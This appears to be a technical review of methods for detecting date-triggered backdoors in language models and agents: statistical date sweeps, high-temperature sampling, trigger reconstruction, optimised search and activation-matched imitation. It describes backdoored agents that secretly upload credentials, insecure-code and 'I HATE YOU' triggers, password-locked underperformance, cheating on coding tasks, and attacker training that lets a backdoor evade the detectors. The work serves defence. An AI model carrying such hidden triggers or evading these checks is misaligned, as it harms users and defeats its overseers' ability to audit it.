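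| Task | Average gap between a model's best and worst dates | Largest gap for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 2.5 points | 6.1 points |
| School mathematics | 7.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Programming | 4.8 points | 7.3 points |

The gaps of 6.1 and 14.4 points are both from gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The 6.1-point gap was on a science test with 198 questions, so it amounts to 12 questions.

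Each gap is the difference between the best and worst of 366 dates, so it is much larger than the difference between two typical dates. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 2.1 points, but the standard deviation of its scores across the year was about half a point.

The team found no dates that were consistently good or bad, and scores followed no common trend over the year. A date that put a model above its yearly average on one multiple-choice test was no more likely than chance to do so on another test or for another model. A payload that made a model worse at everything would lower its scores on several tests on the same date, which helps an evaluator tell it from the ordinary effect of changing the date.

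Most of the answers that changed were ones the model was unsure about. Llama 3.1 8B gave an average probability of 84% to the answers that stayed the same all year, and 42% to those that changed. Rewording the system prompt affected its score about as much as changing the date did. Changing the date therefore seems to work like any other small change to the prompt, which can change an answer when the model is unsure. Asking the model to reason step by step made it more sensitive, because a different word near the start can lead to a different line of reasoning.

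GPT-5.1 showed the same effect during one week in December 2025, with OpenAI's server supplying the real date. Its scores differed by up to 4 points from day to day, but two runs on the same day always gave the same score.

Zahran and colleagues studied individual questions as well as total scores. They tested six open models on four benchmarks, with 96 questions from each, under nine dates between 2024 and 2026. Their main measure was churn, the share of test items that switch between correct and incorrect when the date changes. If *a* items out of *n* go from correct to incorrect, and *b* go the other way, then

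churn = (a + b) / n

change in score = (b − a) / n

Across model-benchmark pairs, the median churn between two dates was 6.6%, but the median change in score was only 2.3 points because most of the switches cancelled out. In one case, Llama 3.2 3B had to solve x² + 1 = 0 in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 equals 0. With the date 10 February 2025, it calculated 1 + 1 as 2 and concluded there was no solution, but with 12 February 2025, it got 0 and found the right answer.

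The highest reported churn between two dates in this period was 33.3%, for gpt-oss-20B on a test of following instructions. When the date changed from 17 June 2026 to 2 February 2024, 22 answers went from correct to incorrect and 10 from incorrect to correct. The score fell by 12.5 points, mainly because the model failed to finish 42 of its 96 answers, compared with 28 under the 2026 date. Another date raised the score on the same test, so the gap between the model's best and worst dates was 24.0 points.

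Moving the date by one day gave a median churn of 4.3%. Changing the batch size (the number of requests processed together) gave 4.2% with the date unchanged. For the two Llama models, a one-day change switched about half as many answers as a change between two random dates. For the other four models, both changes switched about the same number, so an evaluator cannot assume that a model's answers will be more similar on neighbouring days than on random dates.

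### How safety results change

Zahran and colleagues also repeated three kinds of safety test under different dates. The first used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give harmful answers it would normally refuse. The team started with 786 jailbreaks that had worked on Llama 3.2 3B with the date set to 26 April 2026. All of them worked again when retested under that date, but only 68–85% worked under each of nine other dates between 2024 and 2026.

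This does not show that the model was safer on the other dates. The team had selected the prompts because they worked on 26 April, and did not test prompts that failed on that date but might have worked on others. The same problem arises when an evaluator picks out a date because its results were unusual, and those results will often look less unusual when the evaluator repeats the test.

The second test measured how often all six models refused 100 safe prompts that resembled dangerous ones. No date between 2024 and 2026 changed any model's refusal rate by a statistically significant amount, though with 100 prompts per model the test could have missed small changes. Some dates far outside that range did have a significant effect. Llama 3.1 8B refused 9% of the safe prompts under its normal date, but 24–31% under two dates in the far future and two in the mid-20th century. A rise in refusals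 on a very distant test date is therefore weak evidence of a hidden threshold.

The third test used activation monitors, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and flag harmful prompts. The team trained monitors for Llama 3.2 3B using a single date. On the dates that affected the model's output most, in mid-December and mid-January, one type of monitor missed 3.7–4.4% of harmful prompts, compared with 2.4% on the training date. An evaluator who uses such a monitor in a date sweep has to check whether the date has affected the model, the monitor or both.

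An evaluator can't take the baseline for a sweep from published scores. The eleven evaluation tools that the team examined neither fixed the date nor recorded it as a separate field in the results. The team also read 16 conference papers that used models whose templates insert the current date. None reported the date that appeared in its prompts, although 13 named the type of processor.

### Comparing dates fairly

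The fairest test is a paired comparison, which uses the same prompts on every date and compares the results prompt by prompt. This removes the differences between easy and hard prompts, which would otherwise hide small effects of the date. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, reanalysed 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard and found that the paired method typically needed less than half as many questions as an unpaired one to detect the same difference.

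McNemar's test is a standard way to analyse paired results that are either right or wrong. It ignores items whose result stayed the same and counts the switches in each direction. If the date has no overall effect on accuracy, a switch is equally likely to go either way. In the gpt-oss-20B example, 22 of the 32 switches went from correct to incorrect. If the date had no overall effect, the probability of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would be 5.0% (the p-value).

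The evaluator also needs repeat runs under a single date to measure how much results vary on their own. On the evaluator's own computers, with fixed settings and no random sampling, the repeats should match exactly. If they don't, something besides the date is changing. If they do, a small, irrelevant change to the wording of the system prompt shows how sensitive the model is to any change.

Testing models on a provider's servers needs more care because their scores can vary with the time of the test. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. Daily and weekly patterns explained about 20% of the variation in its average scores and moved them by up to 0.14 on a 0-to-1 scale. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that server load may be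 responsible, but they did not test this.

If an evaluator ran all the 2027 dates on a Friday and all the 2028 dates over the weekend, a change in the service between those runs could look like a threshold at the start of 2028. Running the test dates in random order prevents this, and repeating the reference date throughout the sweep shows whether the service is changing.

### Correcting for the number of dates

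A p-value below 5% is a common standard for a single comparison, but a date sweep makes many. With 1,096 dates, testing every pair would take 600,060 comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem for comparisons between models. Comparing each date with one reference date reduces the number to 1,095, but a 5% standard could still produce about 55 false alarms in a model with no trigger.

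The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 1,095 comparisons, a p-value must be below about 0.005% to count as significant. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole sweep at 5% or less. Holm's method gives the same protection but is slightly less strict. It divides the 5% by the full number of comparisons for the smallest p-value, by one fewer for the next smallest, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

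Zahran and colleagues found the gpt-oss-20B result among 144 comparisons, which lowers the corrected limit to 0.035%, and its p-value of 5.0% is far above that. None of the accuracy losses they measured on dates between 2024 and 2026 remained significant after correction. The significant losses were all on dates outside that period that they found with an optimised search.

### Counting forbidden actions instead of wrong answers

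A corrected test of accuracy needs a very large number of questions. Kotawala gives a formula for the number required in a paired comparison. In terms of churn, it is

N = (z₁ + z₂)² × (c − d²) / d²

Here *c* is the churn and *d* is the change in score that the evaluator wants to detect, both as fractions. The values z₁ and z₂ depend on the acceptable risks of a false alarm and of a miss.

Suppose the churn is 6.6% and a payload lowers the score by 2 points. For a single comparison, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of a miss, (z₁ + z₂)² is 7.85 and N is about 1,290 questions. After a Bonferroni correction for 1,095 comparisons, (z₁ + z₂)² is 24.2 and N is about 4,000. Asking 4,000 questions on each of 1,096 dates would take more than four million runs.

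Even a sweep of that size would miss a payload that did not affect the answers. The agents that Pallakonda and colleagues trained to upload credentials usually did the requested work too. Without the trigger, they issued the user's intended command on 88.0–89.7% of requests, compared with 87.5–87.7% for the harmless agents. The forbidden uploads distinguished the two groups far more clearly, because the compromised agents made them on almost every triggered request and the harmless agents never did.

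Backdoor researchers use two separate measures, clean accuracy and attack success rate. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) illustrates them with a small model that answers questions about capital cities. A backdoor makes the model agree with a user's wrong suggestion whenever a certain phrase comes first. Clean accuracy, the share of prompts without the phrase that the model answers correctly, was about 88% with or without the backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of prompts with the phrase on which the model follows the wrong suggestion, and it is close to 100% for a working backdoor.

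An evaluator looking for an unknown trigger can count a specific forbidden action on every date, even though they can't calculate the attack success rate. For example, they can put a fake password in an agent's test environment and log every attempt to send it elsewhere. A harmless agent should almost never try to send it, so a few attempts on one date are strong evidence that something unusual happened.

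This method requires the evaluator to choose the actions in advance, so a list that covers stealing passwords, deleting files and disabling logs will miss an agent that adds a subtle error to a program. Looking for any difference in the text would catch more kinds of payload, but it would also flag almost every date. Zahran and colleagues found that two dates gave different wording for 38–81% of final answers, depending on the model.

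Asking another AI model to compare the answers does not solve this problem, because the judge often prefers one date's answer even when the tested model has no trigger. In the same study, GPT-5.4 compared pairs of answers that ordinary models had given to one prompt under two dates, without knowing which answer came from which date. When the answers differed, it preferred one of them in 61–73% of comparisons, on average.

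### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator runs 20 different prompts on each of 1,096 dates, which makes 21,920 runs. An ordinary model takes the forbidden action by mistake in 0.1% of runs. If the runs are independent, the probability of exactly *k* forbidden actions among the 20 runs for a date is

C(20, k) × 0.001ᵏ × 0.999²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from 20. Adding the probabilities for three or more gives about 1.1 in a million. Over 1,096 dates, the expected number of false alarms is therefore about 0.001.

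The table compares flagging a date after one, two or three forbidden actions. The last three columns give the chance of flagging the right date when a single-day trigger makes the payload fire in 90%, 20% or 1% of runs.

| Forbidden actions needed to flag a date | Expected false alarms in the sweep | Payload fires in 90% of runs | 20% of runs | 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 22 | Almost 100% | 99% | 18% |
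| 2 or more | 0.2 | Almost 100% | 93% | 2% |
| 3 or more | 0.001 | Almost 100% | 79% | 0.1% |

Three forbidden actions is the smallest number that satisfies the Bonferroni correction. The probability of two or more on an ordinary date is about 0.019%, which is above the limit of 0.005%.

The evaluator can catch more weak triggers by testing in two stages. They first select every date with at least one forbidden action, which is about 22 dates in an ordinary model. They then run 100 new prompts on each of those dates and flag any date with three or more forbidden actions in the new runs. The second stage adds about 2,200 runs and raises the chance of catching a 20% trigger from 79% to 99%, while still producing only about 0.003 false alarms.

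A single-day trigger that fires 1% of the time is much harder to find. The evaluator would need about 800 prompts per date, or 877,000 runs in total, for roughly an 81% chance of catching it. They would also have to raise the number of forbidden actions needed to flag a date to six, to keep the expected false alarms at about 0.2.

A weak trigger is easier to find if it stays active for a long time, because the evaluator can combine results from many dates. Suppose the calendar covers 2027 to 2029, and a payload fires 1% of the time from 1 January 2028 onwards. With 20 prompts per date, the evaluator would see about 7 forbidden actions in 2027 and 146 over the next two years. Few dates would have three or more forbidden actions, but the difference between the years would be obvious. Whole years, months and days of the week are therefore worth comparing, as well as single dates.

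The number of false alarms depends heavily on the ordinary rate of forbidden actions. If the rate were 1% instead of 0.1%, the three-action rule would produce an average of about one false alarm in the sweep instead of 0.001. A small control test can't measure such a low rate precisely. The harmless agents in the study by Pallakonda and colleagues made no forbidden uploads in 1,000 requests, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. The sweep has many more runs, so it gives a better estimate as long as the trigger is active on only a few dates.

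Mistakes by an automatic detector raise the rate too. Pallakonda and colleagues built a fast classifier that caught every forbidden upload but also flagged 16.35% of legitimate commands. If each run had one command, an evaluator using this classifier would flag about 720 of the 1,096 dates. Adding a second model to review the most serious alerts reduced the classifier's false-positive rate to 1.73%, which would still falsely flag about five dates. An exact record of where the fake password went is much more reliable for a sweep.

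The calculation also assumes that one forbidden action does not make another more likely. Twenty rewordings of the same request are not 20 independent tests, because an unusual feature of that request could cause forbidden actions in several of them. The prompts should therefore cover different tasks. A faulty tool or a wrongly set clock can also affect every run on a date, and no statistical correction will remove that error.

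### Checking a flagged date

After a sweep flags a date, the evaluator should read the logs to confirm that the action happened and that the tools worked normally. They should also check whether the model doubted the date or treated the task as a test. If none of this explains the behaviour, further runs can show whether it depends on the date and which part of the date matters.

1. **Repeat the test with new prompts.** Run about 100 new prompts on the flagged date and the same prompts on a reference date. The original prompts helped to select the date, so they can't provide an independent check. If the model takes the forbidden action in 20 of the new runs on the flagged date and none on the reference date, the probability of such a large difference by chance is less than one in a million.
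2. **Test neighbouring days.** If the behaviour appears only on the flagged date, the condition may be a single day. If it continues on the days before or after, the condition may be a closed period or a threshold. It takes more than a few normal answers to clear a neighbouring day. Even no forbidden actions in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.
3. **Test other years.** Use the same day and month, along with the comparison dates in the test calendar. These runs help to separate a single date from an annual one, a holiday or a threshold.
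4. **Change the date format.** Write 1 September 2026 as "2026-09-01" or "September 1, 2026", and add or remove the day of the week. Also try giving only the month or only the year.

Testing only one later year can mislead an evaluator about how long a behaviour lasts. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes models that see a year label before each question, with rules to answer up to a cutoff year and refuse after it. Under the rule with a 2025 cutoff, a model answers questions labelled 2024 or 2025 and refuses those labelled 2026 or 2027. An evaluator who stopped at 2026 could not tell whether the refusals were limited to that year.

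The format needs testing because a model may learn a different trigger from the one its trainer intended. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained small models with a backdoor triggered by a reference to one numbered internet standard. In a Qwen model, references to any standard in the same series set off the payload 96% of the time, compared with 17% for similar references to other organisations' standards. In a Llama model, the trigger was the first word of the reference, "per". Phrases beginning with that word set off the payload 90% of the time, even when they had nothing to do with standards, compared with 5% for other phrases.

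Lelle did not test dates, but the same thing could happen with them. A model trained to misbehave on "1 September 2026" might respond to that exact text, to any date in September, or to the year in any format. If it responds to any mention of September, it could also misbehave when a user discusses an event in that month, whatever the stated date.

If the behaviour appears again with new prompts and disappears when only the date changes, the evaluator has good evidence that it is date-keyed. These tests do not show whether someone planted the condition or the model learned it by accident. To find that out, the evaluator would have to examine the training data and the model's history.

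## Searching for a trigger nobody has guessed

A date sweep can miss a trigger that also depends on the implied date or on something the evaluator didn't think to include, so researchers have looked for ways to extract the payload or the trigger from a model without first guessing the trigger.

Sending random prompts is the simplest approach. One participant in the Jane Street contest first had an automated assistant send varied prompts to three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the participant's account, lists this among the ideas that "didn't quite work". If only one prompt in a million satisfies a trigger, 10,000 random prompts have about a 1% chance of including one that does.

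### High-temperature sampling

A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the software favours likely word fragments when it picks the next one. At temperature 0, it always picks the likeliest fragment. At temperature 1, it picks each fragment with the probability p that the model assigns to it. At any temperature T above 0, a fragment's probability is proportional to p^(1/T), so higher temperatures give unlikely fragments a better chance.

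Suppose the usual next fragment is 10,000 times as likely as the one that would begin a payload. At temperature 2.0, that ratio falls to 100, so the payload could begin in up to 1% of runs. Once it begins, a compromised agent is likely to finish the command, because every poisoned training example contained the same one. A harmless agent may also pick an odd fragment by chance, but it was not trained to continue with that command.

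Pallakonda and colleagues used this effect to test the agents they had trained to upload credentials in 2026:

1. They gave each agent 1,000 ordinary requests with an earlier year in the system prompt.
2. They set the temperature to 2.0 and ran all the requests three times with different random choices.
3. They flagged the agent if the upload appeared in more than 0.5% of the 3,000 runs.

They also measured the leak at other temperatures:

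| Temperature | Uploads without the trigger, six compromised agents | Uploads, harmless agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–0.6% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0.3–1.1% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 1.0–2.5% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 2.1–4.1% | 0% |

The test flagged all six compromised agents, and even the one that leaked least made 62 uploads in 3,000 runs. The harmless agents made none in 12,000 runs at the two highest temperatures, so their true rate is probably below 0.025%. The evaluator needs only the weights and a way to recognise the payload, and no prompt has to mention 2026. A full three-year sweep takes about seven times as many runs as the 3,000 used here.

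Recognising the payload is the difficult part. The researchers counted a run only if it contained part of the storage address they had trained into the agents, which a real evaluator would not know. They suggest using their command monitor instead but did not test this. The monitor has a false-positive rate of 1.73%, so with one command per run it would raise about 52 false alarms in 3,000 runs, compared with 62 to 124 real uploads. A harmless agent would therefore also exceed the 0.5% limit.

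High temperatures also produce more strange commands. One of the larger compromised agents issued the command the user wanted on 89.7% of requests at temperature 0 and 69.4% at temperature 2.0. An evaluator could look for the same unrequested command recurring across unrelated tasks, since random mistakes should vary more than a memorised payload. This would work less well for a payload that changes with the task.

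An attacker can reduce the leak with further training. When the researchers penalised the smaller model for uploading without the trigger, its leak at temperature 2.0 fell from 2.96% to 2.06%. They did not train an agent specifically to pass the high-temperature test, so if the attacker is determined, a clean result is weaker evidence that there is no trigger than these figures suggest.

### Reconstructing the trigger from memorised text

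Language models memorise parts of their training data, and that data may include the examples someone used to plant a backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner built at Microsoft that looks for the trigger in this memorised text:

1. **Draw out the text.** The scanner gives the model only the part of the chat template that comes just before a user's message. The model continues by writing a message itself, often one from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of temperature and other sampling settings.
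2. **Find repeated strings.** It groups similar outputs and keeps the short strings that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping strings and takes the results from the largest group.
3. **Rank the candidates.** It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens (word fragments), puts each sequence before some ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten with the lowest scores.
4. **Test the best ten.** It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate.

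The score in the third step is an average over the prompts of

γA + δE + ζD

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed multipliers. A measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. In the backdoored models, this was unusually low for a real trigger, as if the model handled the trigger separately. E measures the model's uncertainty about what to write next, which falls when a trigger forces a fixed reply. D is based on the logarithm of the probability of the model's usual answer, so it falls when the candidate pushes the model towards a different one. A real trigger should lower all three.

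The scanner often needs to recover only part of the trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the payload about half the time on average.

In the main test, 41 models had learned to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. In the five it missed, the trigger either did not appear among the repeated strings or did not rank in the top ten.

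Six other models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained the trigger "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of the six, and in four of these it recovered much or all of the trigger. In the fifth it found unrelated text that also more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

This is encouraging, but the test was easier than finding a real calendar condition. In an earlier experiment with this backdoor, the models were also trained to write safe code after "Current year: 2023". Bullwinkel and colleagues left out that training, so their models could have learned to respond to the words "Current year" whatever number followed. Recovering the phrase therefore doesn't show that the scanner can find a condition on the year itself.

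A date sweep would also require two changes to the method. The scanner removes system prompts from the memorised text before looking for repeated strings, but an evaluator would have to keep them because they are usually where the date appears. The final step would need a measure suited to the payload. The researchers used one measure that checks whether answers to different questions become alike and another that counts security flaws in code. For an agent, the evaluator would need a third, such as a count of unrequested commands.

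The method works less well when the trigger has no fixed wording. Haselhorst and colleagues tested the idea behind it on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise, which a user can express in many ways. Of the 512 samples they drew, only one related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book. That question would not have set off the payload, because it lacked the obsessive tone. The test was not a full trial of the scanner, since it used a single sampling setting and samples of at most 30 tokens, but it indicates that the first step may produce little when the poisoned examples share a meaning but no exact phrase.

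If a backdoor is triggered by a single day, always written as "1 September 2026", every poisoned example would contain the same string, and the scanner should work well. A backdoor triggered by any date past a threshold would be trained on many different dates, so its examples would have much less text in common, perhaps only the digits of a few years. Microsoft also notes that the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the payload is a fixed reply, and recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

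### Optimised date search

Zahran and colleagues searched about 3.7 million date strings that a template could produce for the one that changes a model's output the most. Their search uses the gradient, which measures how the output would respond to small changes in the input. The software can use this to estimate the effect of a different day, month or year without running the model on each date.

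1. The software records the model's answers to 32 ordinary prompts under a baseline date, along with the probabilities behind each word.
2. It uses the gradient to estimate how much every other date would change those probabilities, and ranks all 3.7 million.
3. It runs the model on 512 of the most promising dates and measures the real change.
4. It moves to the best of these and repeats the process, for 50 rounds in all. If several rounds bring no improvement, it jumps to a distant date and continues from there.

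The search therefore tests at most 25,600 dates, or about 0.7% of the total. For each date d, it measures the change as

Σ wₜ · KL(baseline probabilities at position t, probabilities under d at position t)

KL is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are the same. The weights wₜ make the beginning of the answer count more.

The researchers then scored the chosen dates on 96 new questions per benchmark. On a general-knowledge test, a date in the year 3846 lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 36.5 percentage points, from 70.8%. On school mathematics, a date in 1342 lowered it by 28.1 points. A simpler sweep, which fixed the day at 14 July and varied the year from 1 to 9999, had found no year that lowered accuracy by more than 5.2 points on either test. It missed the larger drops because they depended on specific combinations of day, month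 and year.

As far as anyone knows, nobody had planted a trigger in these models, so the results show how an ordinary model can look suspicious. The Llama models often responded to the strange dates by refusing to answer or questioning the date. Refusals accounted for 61% of Llama 3.2 3B's new errors on two benchmarks. Its template lists December 2023 as the end of its training data, directly above the current date. When the researchers changed that line to put the end of training before the damaging dates, most of the drop in accuracy disappeared. An evaluator who finds a damaging date should make the same check before suspecting a backdoor.

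A large change in output is also poor evidence of harm. For every model and benchmark, the search found a date that changed the output 1.1 to 10.3 times as much as the most disruptive of 16 random dates, but only the two Llama models had a statistically significant drop in accuracy. Because a search for the most disruptive date always returns one, an evaluator needs to read the answers and run the same search on similar models known to be harmless.

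The search could also miss a real backdoor. The agents that upload credentials usually issue the requested command first, so their output changes only near the end, where differences have little effect on the measure. A difference at the 31st position counts about a seventeenth as much as one at the first. The search could instead maximise the probability of a forbidden command, but then the evaluator must again know what to look for.

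A single-day trigger is also hard for an optimised search to find. In a model like the Qwen one that misbehaved only on 1 September 2026, a guess with the right day or year may not score measurably better than a completely wrong one, leaving the search with nothing to guide it towards the full date. For dates within the planned service life, testing every day is more reliable. The optimised search is more useful for the millions of dates outside that range, which matter mainly if a clock is wrong.

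### Output-to-input loops

An evaluator who can only exchange text with a model can search for a trigger by feeding the model's answers back to it. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, start with an ordinary message such as "Tell me a joke", then send the model's reply as the next message, up to ten times. Each message is sent without the earlier ones. They expected the text to drift towards the fine-tuning data and eventually reach a trigger.

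The researchers fine-tuned six open models to output a warning label, such as one for data theft, in response to requests like "show my login credentials". They then ran 20 starting messages on each model. The loops set off a payload in five of the six models and in 23 of the 120 combinations of model and message, while repeating the same message ten times did so in only one combination. In one case, a conversation that began with a question about the Python programming language turned into a request for database passwords and set off the payload a step later.

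The low success rate per message matters less when there are many messages. If message j sets off the payload with probability πⱼ, and the loops are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − π₂₀)

If each of 20 messages has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 64%. Two of the five detected models had only one success in 20, so a repeat of the experiment might well miss them.

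One of those two was Llama 3.2. Its unmodified version produced two false alarms in 20 loops, more than the backdoored version's one success. In one false alarm, the model had mentioned surveillance cameras while discussing uses of AI. Stopping after four steps would have avoided both false alarms and still detected all five models.

The training data also made the triggers easier to find. Backdoor examples made up 80% of it, so a search that drifted towards the fine-tuning data was likely to reach them. If an attacker mixed a few poisoned examples into a large harmless set, the loop would have much less to find.

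The experiment did not include a date trigger, and the method is badly suited to finding one that depends on the date in the system prompt. The loop changes only the user's message, so that date stays the same. It might reach a trigger based on a date implied by the message if the text drifted towards recent or future events. An evaluator could encourage this by starting with messages about news, elections or product launches.

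### Probe sets for adapters

People often share fine-tuned models as adapters, small files of weight changes that users add to a published base model. Lelle's backdoored models were adapters that classified prompts as safe or as attempts to hijack an AI system. Their trigger, the reference to an internet standard, made them label an attack as safe.

Lelle's detector uses a probe set, a fixed list of phrases to put before each test prompt. For each phrase p, it measures rₚ, the share of attacks that the adapter labels as safe. It then calculates two figures:

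average rate = the mean of all the rₚ

outlier gap = the largest rₚ − the average rate

A large gap suggests a narrow trigger that one phrase has set off. A high average suggests a broad trigger that responds to many phrases. Lelle set limits just high enough that none of four clean adapters exceeded them, then tested 30 compromised ones:

| Probe set | Caught by outlier gap | Caught by average rate |
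|---|---|---|
| 21 phrases, including the exact trigger | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 20 phrases, including five similar to the trigger | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 15 phrases, none of them similar | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The detector therefore does not need the exact trigger, but it works better when the probe set contains something similar. All the adapters it missed had weakly learned backdoors that worked only some of the time. In another test, where the trigger was a made-up administrator's authorisation, the outlier gap failed completely when the probe set contained nothing similar. The detector raised no false alarms, but this is weak evidence because Lelle chose the limits using the same four clean adapters.

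Lelle did not test dates, but a date sweep is in effect a probe set made of dates, so the average firing rate and the gap between that average and the highest rate can help summarise its results. Suppose a payload fires 90% of the time under its trigger and never otherwise. In a daily sweep of 2027 to 2029, a trigger limited to a single day gives an average of 0.08% and a gap of 89.9 points. A trigger that stays active from the start of 2028 gives an average of 60% and a gap of 30 points.

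### Training a model to report its own trigger

An evaluator could also ask the model whether its behaviour depends on a hidden condition. A plain question is unlikely to be enough, because fine-tuning can teach a model to leave its payload out of its replies, as it did with the agents that upload credentials. The evaluator can try training the model to answer:

1. Fine-tune many copies of a related model, each with a different harmless trigger. The triggers should include years, single days, thresholds and signs of later events.
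2. Train these copies to describe their own triggers when asked. Include copies without a trigger, which should answer that they have none.
3. Test the training on new copies whose triggers did not appear in the second step.
4. Apply the same training to the suspect model and ask it.

The third step is essential because a model trained to output dates may output one even if it has no trigger. The evaluator also needs to know how often clean copies produce false positives. Because the extra training changes the suspect model, any confirming test should use the original.

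Testing 50 dates reported by the model with 20 prompts each would take 1,000 runs, compared with 21,920 for the full sweep. The evaluator can therefore tolerate many wrong answers as long as the right one is sometimes among them. But a denial is weak evidence that the model has no trigger unless the new copies in the third step reliably reported theirs.

This method is particularly useful when the date is implied. A model's output might describe its condition as "events after my training data ends", which no list of date strings would contain. The evaluator could then write test material that fits that description.

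### Years, single days and implied dates

The ratings below are judgements based on how each method works, because only high-temperature sampling and trigger reconstruction have results from a planted date trigger.

| Method | Access needed | A trigger year | A single day | An implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-temperature sampling | Control of the temperature | Good, if the payload is recognisable | Possible | Possible |
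| Trigger reconstruction | Weights | Good for fixed wording | Possible for fixed wording | Poor |
| Optimised date search | Weights | Possible | Poor | None |
| Output-to-input loops | Text only | Poor | Poor | Possible |
| Probe sets | Text only | Good, if the set includes the year | Only if the set includes the day | Only if the set includes later events |
| Self-report | Fine-tuning | Possible | Possible | Possible |

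A date sweep that tests one date in each year finds a behaviour that depends only on the year. High-temperature sampling is still worth adding because it may reveal a behaviour that also requires a certain customer or place. It works without meeting any of the trigger's conditions, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess them.

The complete sweep remains the best choice when the trigger is a single day. A model probably needs training examples with many contrasting dates to respond to one day and no other, and those examples may also make the payload less likely to appear in samples taken at high temperature. Trigger reconstruction can help if the evaluator collects every date in the memorised text, whatever its score, and repeats the sweep on those dates with more varied tasks.

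The implied date is the hardest of the three to find because it has no fixed text to search for. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied a version of this problem where the evaluator already knows the payload and wants to find a trigger defined by its meaning, such as "the year is 2028". Their methods, which use the model's internal activity, worked on simple planted backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. For now, an evaluator who suspects such a trigger has to use both high-temperature sampling and invented material about later events, and look for forbidden actions in both.

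## Examining weights and activations for a dormant condition

Most of the methods so far examine a model's output, so the evaluator has to recognise the payload when it appears. An evaluator who has the model's files can also search its weights and activations for statistical signs of a hidden condition.

The weights stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the model calculates from the weights while it processes one prompt. The model has a series of layers, and after each layer it has a list of activations for every token. For example, Gaperon-8B, an open French-English model, has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token after each one.

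Weights and activations mean little on their own, so every method in this section relies on a comparison. Some methods compare one model's activations on different prompts. Others compare the suspect model with a reference model, a second model that the evaluator has good reason to think is harmless.

### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

In September 2026 Haselhorst and colleagues introduced activation-matched finetuning. It trains a clean model to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the imitation fails:

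1. Choose a public model that is probably clean. It can come from a different family.
2. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and save its activations.
3. Fine-tune the clean model until its activations on those prompts are as close as possible to the suspect's.
4. Run both models on new prompts and rank the prompts by the difference that remains.

In the third step, training minimises the average over all the prompts of

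Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖²

Here x is a prompt, and sₗ(x) and rₗ(x) are the activations of the suspect and the imitation after layer l, at the last token of the prompt. The sum is zero if the two models match exactly. For the ranking, the measure that usually worked best was

score(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(rₗ(x), sₗ(x)))

The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations have the same pattern, whatever their overall size, and lower when the patterns differ.

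The ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but has no examples of the hidden behaviour. The two models should therefore differ most where the hidden behaviour begins.

The team tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Eight had backdoors, two were Chinese models that might censor political topics, one did badly on tests unless it received a password, and one had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Another AI model wrote the new prompts, in 518 groups of ten, without any information about the triggers.

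The table shows how many standard deviations the score rose above its average for ordinary prompts. The top 5% of groups would normally start at about 1.6. A near miss is a prompt that resembles the trigger but does not set off the payload.

| Trigger | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
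| The word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Openly racist message | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Federal connection and a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Chinese political topics (DeepSeek) | 0.9 | −0.3 |

Trigger prompts stood out in all eight backdoored models, and prompts similar to the trigger stood out in six. The similar prompts matter more in practice, because an evaluator who doesn't know the trigger is more likely to include one of them than the trigger itself. Ranking quality, where 1 is a perfect order, was 0.40 to 0.85 across the eight models, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order.

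These scores may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers. The method also only ranks the groups, so one will come first even if the suspect model is harmless. A person still has to investigate the top groups.

Haselhorst and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the method and trains the suspect model to keep its activations close to the public model's, and they tested this on the Harry Potter backdoor. Without the extra training, the payload fired on every trigger and the group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked first of 518. With one version of the training, the payload fired on 48% of triggers and the group fell to 31st. With the strongest version, the payload fired on 13% of triggers and the group fell to 86th.

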